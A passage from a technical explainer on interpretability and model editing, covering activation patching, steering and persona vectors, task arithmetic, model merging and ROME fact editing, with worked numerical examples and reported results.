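The adapters clearly help the small model, and producing a separate one for each task works better than fine-tuning once for all of them. The main comparison, with the 32-billion-parameter model, is less convincing, because gpt-oss-20B is smaller and did much better. Prompting a 4-billion-parameter model also beat the compiled adapters on four outside datasets of reviews, comments and text messages, by between 0.4 and 11.8 points. The method is therefore most useful on a device that has little memory and repeats the same task many times. The same group's *Compile by Training*, from October 2026,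 starts from the compiled adapter and fine-tunes it for each function, which loses some of the speed.

### Can a weight update replace a prompt?

Doc-to-LoRA learns to turn text into weights from millions of examples. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive the update from the structure of a transformer, building on an earlier proof by Dherin and colleagues. Consider one token in one block. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP when the prompt lacks an instruction, and a + δ the vector when the instruction is there. The MLP's first matrix W then needs an update Δ that makes up for the missing δ:

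```
Δ = W·δ·aᵀ / ‖a‖²
(W + Δ)·a = W·a + W·δ = W·(a + δ)
```

This is a rank-one update, and the MLP now computes exactly what it would have computed with the instruction. (The running sum also carries δ past the MLP, so one adds δ to the block's output as well.) For example, take the first matrix of the two-unit network, with a = (2, 1) and δ = (0, 1):

```
[1  −1]     [−0.4  −0.2]     [0.6  −1.2]
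[1   1]  +  [ 0.4   0.2]  =  [1.4   1.2]
```

The new matrix turns (2, 1) into (0, 4), the same result the old one gives for (2, 2). But if another token's vector is (−1, 2), the update has no effect, because that vector is at right angles to (2, 1). The exact equivalence therefore needs a different update for every token, and computing each one requires running the model with the instruction anyway.

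It also doesn't show that the model handles a prompt by anything like editing its weights, because a suitable update is bound to exist either way, as with Golden's matrices for single texts.

To test whether one fixed update can replace all of these, Mazzawi and colleagues average the δ vectors into a fixed steering direction and use least squares to find the single matrix update that best fits all the examples. They apply both layer by layer. With ten examples, Gemma 3 1B learned to add or multiply three single-digit numbers without an instruction in the prompt, and got every test problem right. For naming capitals and the countries they belong to, accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

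They also stored small invented dictionaries in the weights and asked for the entries, either in the wording used to compute the update or in new wording:

| Entries | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With the dictionary in the prompt, the model correctly answered every question in its original wording. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop on reworded questions to overfitting. The update is mostly fitted to particular activations, and a reworded question produces different ones.

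### How much was already in the host network?

If a frozen network handles a new signal well, it must already have some of the necessary ability. Perez and colleagues tested their trained system on questions that people had written freely, with new words and ideas. They then retrained only the part that reads the question, leaving the image network unchanged, and accuracy rose from 56.6% to 75.9%. The image network's features were therefore already good enough for many questions that the system had previously got wrong.

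They also found some structure in the scales and shifts. A system that had never seen cyan cubes tended to miscount them. For a question about cyan cubes, they took the scales and shifts for cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.7% on the questions where this substitution was possible. Colour and shape must have been at least partly separable in the scales and shifts that controlled the image network.

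It is harder to tell where an ability comes from when the addition is larger. A compiled adapter is about a fifteenth of the size of the interpreter it modifies. The small model may already have had abilities that prompting failed to bring out, or the adapter may have supplied them. Either could explain the jump from 9.8% to 73.8%, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues call the adapter opaque and compare it to a compiled program without its source code.

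One can at least find out what a generated adapter contains. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) loads an adapter made from a paper into the base model and questions the model with no document in the prompt. It does the same with points halfway between two papers. The answers describe the content in ordinary language, but because they are model outputs, they don't show which of the adapter's numbers store which fact.

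## What happens when a network's internal activations are changed while it runs?

Changing a network's activations affects only one forward pass, unlike changing its weights. If h is the original activation at a chosen layer, h* is the new one and f is the rest of the network, the output becomes f(h*) instead of f(h). Researchers choose h* differently depending on whether they want to measure how much a part of the network matters, find out what information it carries, or control the output.

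### Units that produce trees and doors

An influential early example is *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. It investigated whether these networks have internal variables for objects such as trees, or only for patterns of pixels.

A unit in these networks produces a small grid of activations, one for each location in the picture. Bau and colleagues enlarged each grid to the size of the finished picture and marked where the activation was high. They used another network to label every pixel as tree, door, sky and so on, and compared the marked area with the area given each label. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area. If a unit marks 40 pixels, the trees cover 60, and 30 are in both, the score is 30/70, or 0.43. One unit in a network that generates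 pictures of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.

A match does not prove that the unit produces the object. To test this, they forced a set of units to zero, or to a constant k that is typical of the object, and left the other activations r alone:

```
ablated picture  = f(0, r)
inserted picture = f(k, r)
causal effect    = average tree area when inserted − average tree area when ablated
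```

Bau and colleagues searched for the sets of 20 units, out of 512 in a layer, with the largest effect on each kind of object. Ablating these sets removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated pictures of conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They suspect that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. The test can't rule out another explanation, that more than 20 units produce chairs.

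When the researchers switched on 20 door units at one spot on a building, a door appeared there with a size, material and angle that suited the building. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppress a door that doesn't fit, but the researchers could not explain how.

They also used ablation to repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person looking through sample pictures could find 20 units that were active where the pictures had visible flaws. Switching these units off improved FID, the measure of image quality from the grafting experiments, from 43.16 to 27.14 on pictures that strongly activated them. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. These pictures were the worst cases, so typical pictures probably improve less.

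In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the group switched off 20 tree units in a network that generates pictures of churches. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers think the generator had already computed what was behind the trees. But later layers could also have filled the gap after the tree signal was gone, just as they fitted the doors to their buildings.

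The follow-up also tested a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In one layer, the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not? | Which of 365 scenes? |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

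Random guessing would score 50% in the first column and 0.27% in the second. The classifier therefore needs these 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and they are nearly sufficient within this layer.

### Swapping the layers of StyleGAN

Layer swapping works on whole stages of a generator instead of single units. StyleGAN, a GAN from Nvidia, builds a picture in stages, from a grid of 4 by 4 locations up to 1,024 by 1,024. The coarse stages control features such as the pose of the head, and the fine ones control features such as lighting. Pinkney and Adler (2020), in *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains*, took a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces and fine-tuned a copy on about 5,000 faces from Japanese woodblock prints. They then combined the two models' weights according to the resolution r of each layer:

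```
use the fine-tuned copy's weights   if r ≤ r_swap
use the original model's weights    if r > r_swap
```

With the threshold at 16, the hybrid generated faces with the proportions of a print and the skin and lighting of a photograph. The opposite combination gave faces with natural proportions in the style of a print. Another hybrid, made using a copy fine-tuned on only about 300 cartoon faces, produced realistic-looking people with large eyes and small chins. The original network and this hybrid generated recognisably similar people from the same random input, so the hybrid can also turn a photograph of someone into a cartoonish version.

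This is technically a change to the weights, but the fine layers are the original ones, and only their input changes, because it now comes from another model's coarse layers. No stitching layer is needed because the two models have a common origin. *StyleAlign* (2021) points out that the method works less well when the new pictures are very different from the old ones, because fine-tuning then changes the layers more and they no longer fit together. Pinkney and Adler's paper gives sample pictures as evidence, but no measurements.

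### Ablation and the choice of a replacement

Zero is a natural "off" value for a unit that is active only where there is a tree, but it has no such meaning for most activations. In the two-unit network, the second hidden value is 3 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2). Setting it to 0 lowers both outputs by 3, which makes the unit look important. Setting it to its average over these two inputs, which is also 3, changes nothing, because the value carries no information about which of the two inputs the network received.

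Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of this in LLaMA2-7B. For a short sentence, a middle layer of this model produces about 40,000 activations, of which up to four are enormous. The largest is around 2,000, or 10,000 times the typical size, and these values barely change from one text to the next. The researchers replaced them at the layer where they first appear:

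| Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, so the massive ones act as constants that the later layers depend on, like the biases in a weight file. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations to a single layer and reports better results on several tasks after making the activations of the affected tokens less rigid.

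Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the general problem. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Using the average reduces this risk. Another common choice, resampling, takes the value from a random other input, which is at least a value the component really produces but may suggest the wrong input to later layers. Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least damage:

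```
a* = the value a that minimises the average difference between
     the output with the component set to a and the normal output
```

They compared these methods on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the average. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but a gap this large means that most of the apparent importance under zeroing came from the unsuitable replacement.

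An ablation with a sensible replacement measures how much the network relies on the information from a component, for the inputs tested and with everything else unchanged, but it does not identify that information. A small effect doesn't prove that the component normally does little, because other parts may compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup heads", attention heads that take over when researchers disable the head that usually performs the task. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1 to the correct answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

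### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a forward pass on a second, carefully chosen prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
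3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. This could be the output of a single MLP at the last token of the landmark's name.

If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the saved activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. To measure the shift, one subtracts the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" in each run, and calls the result LD:

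```
recovered effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)
```

These logits are invented:

| Run | Paris | Rome | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Patched | 14 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

The recovered effect is (1.5 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean difference.

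Logits suit this purpose because the components' contributions to them roughly add up, as they do in the residual stream. Probabilities lack this property, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The logit difference can also rise because a patch damages the model and lowers the logit for "Rome", so both logits are worth checking. Here the logit for "Paris" rose by 4, which accounts for more than half of the change.

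Researchers usually repeat the third step for every layer and token. Some results are known in advance. Copying the whole residual stream at the landmark's tokens before the first layer restores the clean prompt, so the recovered effect is 1. Copying it at the last token after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes the logits from it. The results in between show the layer at which the information moves from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt.

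The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre instead shows where it represents the landmark. An older method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's tokens. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with another landmark. They recommend using another landmark, since noise may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

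One can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the right answer, whereas the procedure above tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give opposite results when a component C depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | answer lost |
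| C needs either A or B | answer restored | no effect |

A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component carries relevant information. In the first row of the table, A carries half of what C needs, but restoring A alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, incorrectly states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

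A recovered effect of 0.75 thus means only that, for these two prompts, the activation is enough to restore most of the preference for Paris over Rome. The model may not normally use the activation this way, since a patch can work through a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains that a component's effect may also change when another part of the network changes. Patching one component at a time generally cannot detect this. For example, the formulas a + b and a + b + a·b agree whenever a or b is 0, but give 2 and 3 when both are 1. Kadu and colleagues therefore changed two attention heads together in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for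 a much-studied circuit, but they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Steering with a difference of averages

A patch uses the activations from one particular prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations on any prompt, in order to push the output in a chosen direction. To find the vector, one usually takes two groups of texts that differ in one respect, averages the activations of each group at the same layer, and subtracts:

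```
v  = mean(h for formal texts) − mean(h for casual texts)
h′ = h + α·v
```

The number α sets the strength. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates:

| Texts | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (3, 1) and (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Casual | (0, 2) and (2, 4) | (1, 3) |

The steering vector v is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If a new text has the activation (2, 2), adding v at strength 1 gives (5, 1), which should make the continuation more formal. Adding v at strength −1 gives (−1, 3), which should make the continuation more casual.

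Ideally, the subtraction cancels everything the two groups have in common, including any topics they cover in the same proportions. But if most of the formal texts are about law, then v also points towards law, and steering with it will probably bring in legal vocabulary.

The effect also depends on the layer where the vector is added. If W is the matrix that produces the logits after the last layer, then W(h + αv) = Wh + α·Wv (leaving out normalisation), so adding the vector there changes a given word's score by the same amount in every context. This can make some words more common, but it can't affect the calculation that produced the original scores, Wh. In the first layers, the model has hardly combined the tokens yet, so the difference between the groups mostly reflects individual words. People therefore often steer at a middle layer, after trying several on separate examples.

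If the strength is too high, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Normalisation helps to explain this. Because it evens out the stream's length, what matters is mainly the direction of h + αv, and as α grows this approaches the direction of v, whatever the text. Take two texts with the activations (2, 2) and (−1, 3):

| Strength | First text | Second text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
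| 0 | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) | 0.45 |
| 1 | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.83 |
| 10 | (32, −8) | (29, −7) | 1.00 |

At a strength of 10, the later layers can hardly distinguish the two texts, although the next word should depend on which one the model is continuing. The same thing happens with real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which steering made text less fluent or less varied, or had unstable side effects.

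If steering works, it shows that adding v changes the behaviour. Whether the model itself normally controls the behaviour through v is another question.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic applied this method to character traits, such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. Building one of its "persona vectors" requires only a plain-language description of the trait, from which another model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and questions to ask under both. The vector is again a difference of means, between activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector with a negative strength suppresses the trait, which could correct unwanted changes in a model's character after fine-tuning. Steering along internal directions can also weaken a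 model's safeguards.

The vector can also serve as a measuring instrument. For an activation h, the reading is its projection onto v, meaning how far it extends in that direction:

```
reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖
```

In the example above, ‖v‖ is √10, or about 3.16. The formal mean gives 10/3.16, or 3.2, and the casual mean gives 0. A new text at (3, 2) gives 7/3.16, or 2.2, so it is closer to the formal group. Developers could use such readings to notice when a trait is getting stronger, without changing the model.

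Anthropic also added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it, and the model showed less of the trait once the vector was removed. A later study, also described in the textbook, extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology, and found that adding and subtracting them could control several traits at once.

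### When a straight line leads out of the familiar region

Steering vectors rely on the assumption that a concept varies along a straight line. But the days of the week repeat, and their activations in a language model roughly form a circle. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. The midpoint of the arc would fall between Tuesday and Wednesday, still at a distance of 1 from the centre.

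Wurgaft and colleagues, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28, one of the last of the model's 32 layers, over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To steer from one day's average h0 to another's, h1, they overwrote the activation with 50 points along each of two paths, as t went from 0 to 1:

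```
straight path: (1 − t)·h0 + t·h1
curved path:   s((1 − t)·u0 + t·u1)
```

Here u0 and u1 are the two days' positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. The model's most likely answer moved through the days in order on the curved path, but on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words that are not weekdays sometimes became likely.

Wurgaft and colleagues did the same for months, letters and ages. They measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those that the model produces without steering, so lower is better:

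| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. But both paths end at the same activation, so they are equally good for simply changing Monday to Thursday. The difference matters for changes that stop partway, which include most steering of tone or character. Unlike ordinary steering, the experiment overwrites the activation instead of adding a vector to it.

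In a second test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make the output probabilities change in the natural order, without requiring the activations to stay on the curve. The paths they found still followed the curve fairly closely. The fit (R²) was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24. This is better evidence that the curve matters to how the model works, because the search did not directly favour it.

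Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve that represents the car's position moves the car smoothly up and down the hill. Steering them along a straight line instead garbles the picture, and sometimes the car jumps to another place. Language models can also form curved representations from the prompt alone. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) in which a model reads a series of whole numbers, and its estimates of their mean and variance lie on a curved surface. Steering along the surface changed the estimate of the mean.

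Curves also cause problems for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations down into many separate directions. Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split the curve into directions with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", none of which indicated rhyme. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* concludes that straight directions can capture a curve together, although each one captures only part of it.

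Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the days, letters or ages in advance to fit their curves, and they looked only at the next token. Traits such as flattery have no obvious order and show up over whole conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether such traits also lie on curves, so it is unclear how much this approach would improve persona vectors.

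## Can arithmetic on the weights change one behaviour and leave the rest alone?

One can build a change into a model's weights instead of steering the model on every forward pass. Two ways to do this are to subtract all of one model's weights from another's, or to calculate a small change to a single matrix. Both methods can target one behaviour quite well, but they usually affect others too.

### Adding and subtracting whole models

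A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. With θ0 for the pretrained weights, and θA and θB for the weights after fine-tuning on two tasks:

```
τA = θA − θ0
add:       θ0 + λ·τA
subtract:  θ0 − λ·τA
combine:   θ0 + λ·(τA + τB)
average:   (θA + θB)/2 = θ0 + ½·τA + ½·τB
```

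People choose the strength λ by testing values on separate examples. Adding one vector at λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. The last line shows that averaging two fine-tuned models is the same as adding both task vectors at half strength.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on abusive online comments. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model:

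| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

They tested a thousand outputs per model, so 0.8% is about eight outputs.

Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Across eight image tasks, it lowered the largest version's average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was meant to stay the same, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%.

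Adding the vectors for two image tasks produced a combined model that kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate models. With all eight vectors, it kept 91.2%. Vectors can also be combined by analogy, which made it possible to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. The method starts with the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, adds a vector from ordinary text prediction on Yelp, and subtracts the matching vector for Amazon. This raised a small model's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. For a large model, the gain was 0.1 points.

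### A common origin is necessary but not sufficient

A task vector lists a change for each weight, so it makes sense only in a network where those weights do the same jobs as in the network it came from. This is usually true of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but separately trained networks need their units matched first. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes a test for the effect of a shared start, in which one copies a partly trained network, trains the copies on the same data in different random orders, and checks whether they are still linearly connected. Image classifiers passed this test from early in training onwards, and fine-tuning starts long after that point.

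*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that averaging can transfer abilities even between Qwen-family models of different sizes, once a fixed procedure has made their matrices the same shape. But the transfer works only when one model gets a small share of the average, and the results vary with the pair of models, the direction of the merge and the test.

Even models with a common origin can interfere with each other. Suppose that fine-tuning the two-unit network on task A raises the first output weight from 2 to 4, and fine-tuning it on task B changes the first unit from ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(2·x1 − x2):

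| Network | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 |
| With A's change | 7 | 3 |
| With B's change | 9 | 3 |
| With both changes | 15 | 3 |
| Original plus the two separate effects | 11 | 3 |

For (2, 1), the combined network overshoots by 4. Task B raises the hidden value by 2, and task A's larger output weight then multiplies that increase. Averaging halves both changes and their separate effects, but it cuts the overshoot to a quarter, from 4 to 1. For (1, 2), the changes don't interfere because the first unit is off.

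Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles, and suggested that this is why the vectors interfere so little. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, addition relies critically on this property. But the two vectors in the example interfere even though they change different weights and are therefore exactly at right angles.

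Hidekel and Raviv (2026) provide better evidence in *Watch Where You Linearize*. They fine-tuned CLIP on six image tasks and added a fraction of one task's vector to the model for another. The angle between the two vectors hardly predicted how much accuracy the second model lost (a correlation of 0.12). The loss correlated more strongly (0.75) with how fast the second model's logits start to change as its weights move along the added vector.

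One has to measure this rate at the model that receives the vector. In the example, B's change raises the first hidden value by 2. This adds 2·2 = 4 to the output in the original network, but 4·2 = 8, the correct figure, in the network with A's change. For small additions in the CLIP experiments, the predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 when the rate was measured at the receiving model, and only 0.12 when it was measured at the pretrained model. A complete merge is a larger step, and predicting its effect well took two measurements of the rate along the way.

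*TIES-Merging* (2023) is a popular way to reduce interference. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector. Then, for each weight, it compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones and averages only the changes on the larger side. If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, a plain average gives +0.1, but TIES drops the −0.3 and averages the other two to get +0.3. This can resolve conflicts over a single weight, but not interactions between different weights like those in the example.

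*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures interference one weight at a time, by how much the changes to that weight vary between models. The calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. However, any measure based on weights alone gives the same result for every input, although the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) behave differently.

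Interference also depends on the input in language models. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, compared merged models with the sum of the separate effects, as in the last row of the table, and divided the discrepancy by how far the merge had moved the model's outputs. Combining code with safety training interfered more than combining code with maths, by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions. On maths prompts the difference was only 0.1 points.

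The difference also depended on the prompt format. It was 6.9 points on a set of public code prompts but fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the fine-tuning template. A follow-up study by Zhu traces the fall to the ratio's denominator, so the interaction was still there. Tests in the training format can therefore miss interference that appears with other prompts.

Given all this, addition works surprisingly often. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. It found that the activations of a model with two task vectors are close to a sum of the activations of two models with one vector each. This isn't because the network is nearly linear in its weights around the pretrained model. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP models with such linear approximations, adding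 task vectors gave significantly lower accuracy, although subtracting them worked better than with the original models.

### Merging in practice

Most merging combines models that other people have fine-tuned for their own purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections. The table shows the change in average accuracy on 16 general tests, in points relative to the original model:

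| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

The last two methods reshape the merged update using its main directions. They had worked well on image models with clearly separate tasks, but here they moved the weights much further from the original. TIES had little effect partly because Hitit and colleagues ran it at a tenth of the strength, which had worked best in their trials.

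The gain from task arithmetic is small but consistent, although a single fine-tuned version scored 1.11 points below the original on average. Hitit and colleagues also report that merging beats the best single version for three of the four models. That comparison is hard to trust because the same table lists 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B versions as beating the best one, which is impossible. The tests measure general ability, so they don't show whether a merged model keeps the special skills of its parts.

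Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used specialists that they had trained themselves in nine areas of maths, science and coding. They evaluated 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the average prediction error follows a simple rule, where k is the number of specialists:

```
error = floor + A / (k + b)
```

They explain the rule by treating each task vector as a shared part plus random variation. Averaging k vectors keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the random part by k. Near the pretrained weights, the excess error is roughly proportional to that variance. If b is zero, merging five specialists therefore leaves a fifth of the excess error of a single specialist. In the experiments, most of the gain came from the first five or six. Larger models had a lower error floor and merged more easily.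 *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) likewise found that larger and stronger starting models merge better.

If this explanation is right, averaging mainly preserves what the specialists have in common. Adding one specialist's skill is the opposite aim, and averaging k specialists leaves that skill's vector at only 1/k of its original strength.

Models that do better on their own tasks can do worse when merged. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% on their own tasks, compared with 88.4% after 256 steps. But merging the less-trained models with task arithmetic and TIES gave about 3% higher accuracy.

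Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, reached a similar conclusion with a commercial model. According to its report *Command A* (2025), separate teams started from the same instruction-following model and trained expert models in areas such as coding, safety and long documents. Cohere then took a weighted average of their parameters, after finding that task vectors and other more complicated methods brought no significant improvement. Increasing one expert's share usually improved the merged model in that expert's area, but the harm to other areas was hard to predict.

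To find experts that damaged others, Cohere made merges that left out one expert at a time. Small differences in formatting were sometimes enough to make experts interfere with each other, so each team added some data from other areas to its training. Cohere also trained the merged model further to repair flaws from the merge. Merging took very few resources, but checking each candidate took many, since about 500 measurements informed the final model.

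### A weight matrix as a memory

The second approach changes a single matrix by formula. Here it helps to think of a matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k, so that Wk = v. Suppose a key k* should now return a new value v*. The missing part is r = v* − Wk*, and the smallest change that supplies it is:

```
Δ = r·k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)
(W + Δ)·k* = W·k* + r = v*
```

This is a rank-one update, and it has the same form as the one that replaced a prompt in the work of Mazzawi and colleagues. As an example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the key (1, 0) should now return (0, 1). Then r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1):

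```
[1  0]     [−1  0]     [0  0]
[0  1]  +  [ 1  0]  =  [1  1]
```

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But (1, 1) used to return (1, 1) and now returns (0, 2). For any other key k, the change is:

```
Δ·k = r · (k*ᵀk) / (k*ᵀk*)
```

A key that overlaps with the edited one therefore receives part of the edit, in proportion to the overlap. This causes the side effects, since real keys almost always overlap to some extent.

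### Editing facts with ROME

In a transformer, the second matrix of an MLP can serve as such a memory. The key is the list of neuron activations, and the value is what the matrix writes to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built on this view in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME works as follows:

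1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the version of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name. The MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the name.
2. Average the neuron activations at that token over several texts that mention the Eiffel Tower. This gives the key.
3. Use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Eiffel Tower to be.
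4. Update the matrix by formula.

The formula in step 4 also takes into account which other keys the matrix usually receives. If C is the average of k·kᵀ over keys from ordinary text, the update that disturbs those keys least, on average, is:

```
Δ = r·uᵀ,   with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)
```

ROME protects common keys, but it can change the outputs for rare keys more than the simple edit does. In the example above, u was (1, 0). Suppose that 90% of ordinary keys are (1, 1) and 10% are (0, 1). ROME's formula then gives u = (1, −0.9). The edit adds only 0.1r to the output for the common key (1, 1), but it adds −0.9r to the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the simple edit left unchanged.

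In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit carried over to about 96% of reworded prompts. The score for similar subjects, which the edit should have left unchanged, fell only from 78% to 75%. But an edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which is much easier than getting the model to output it.

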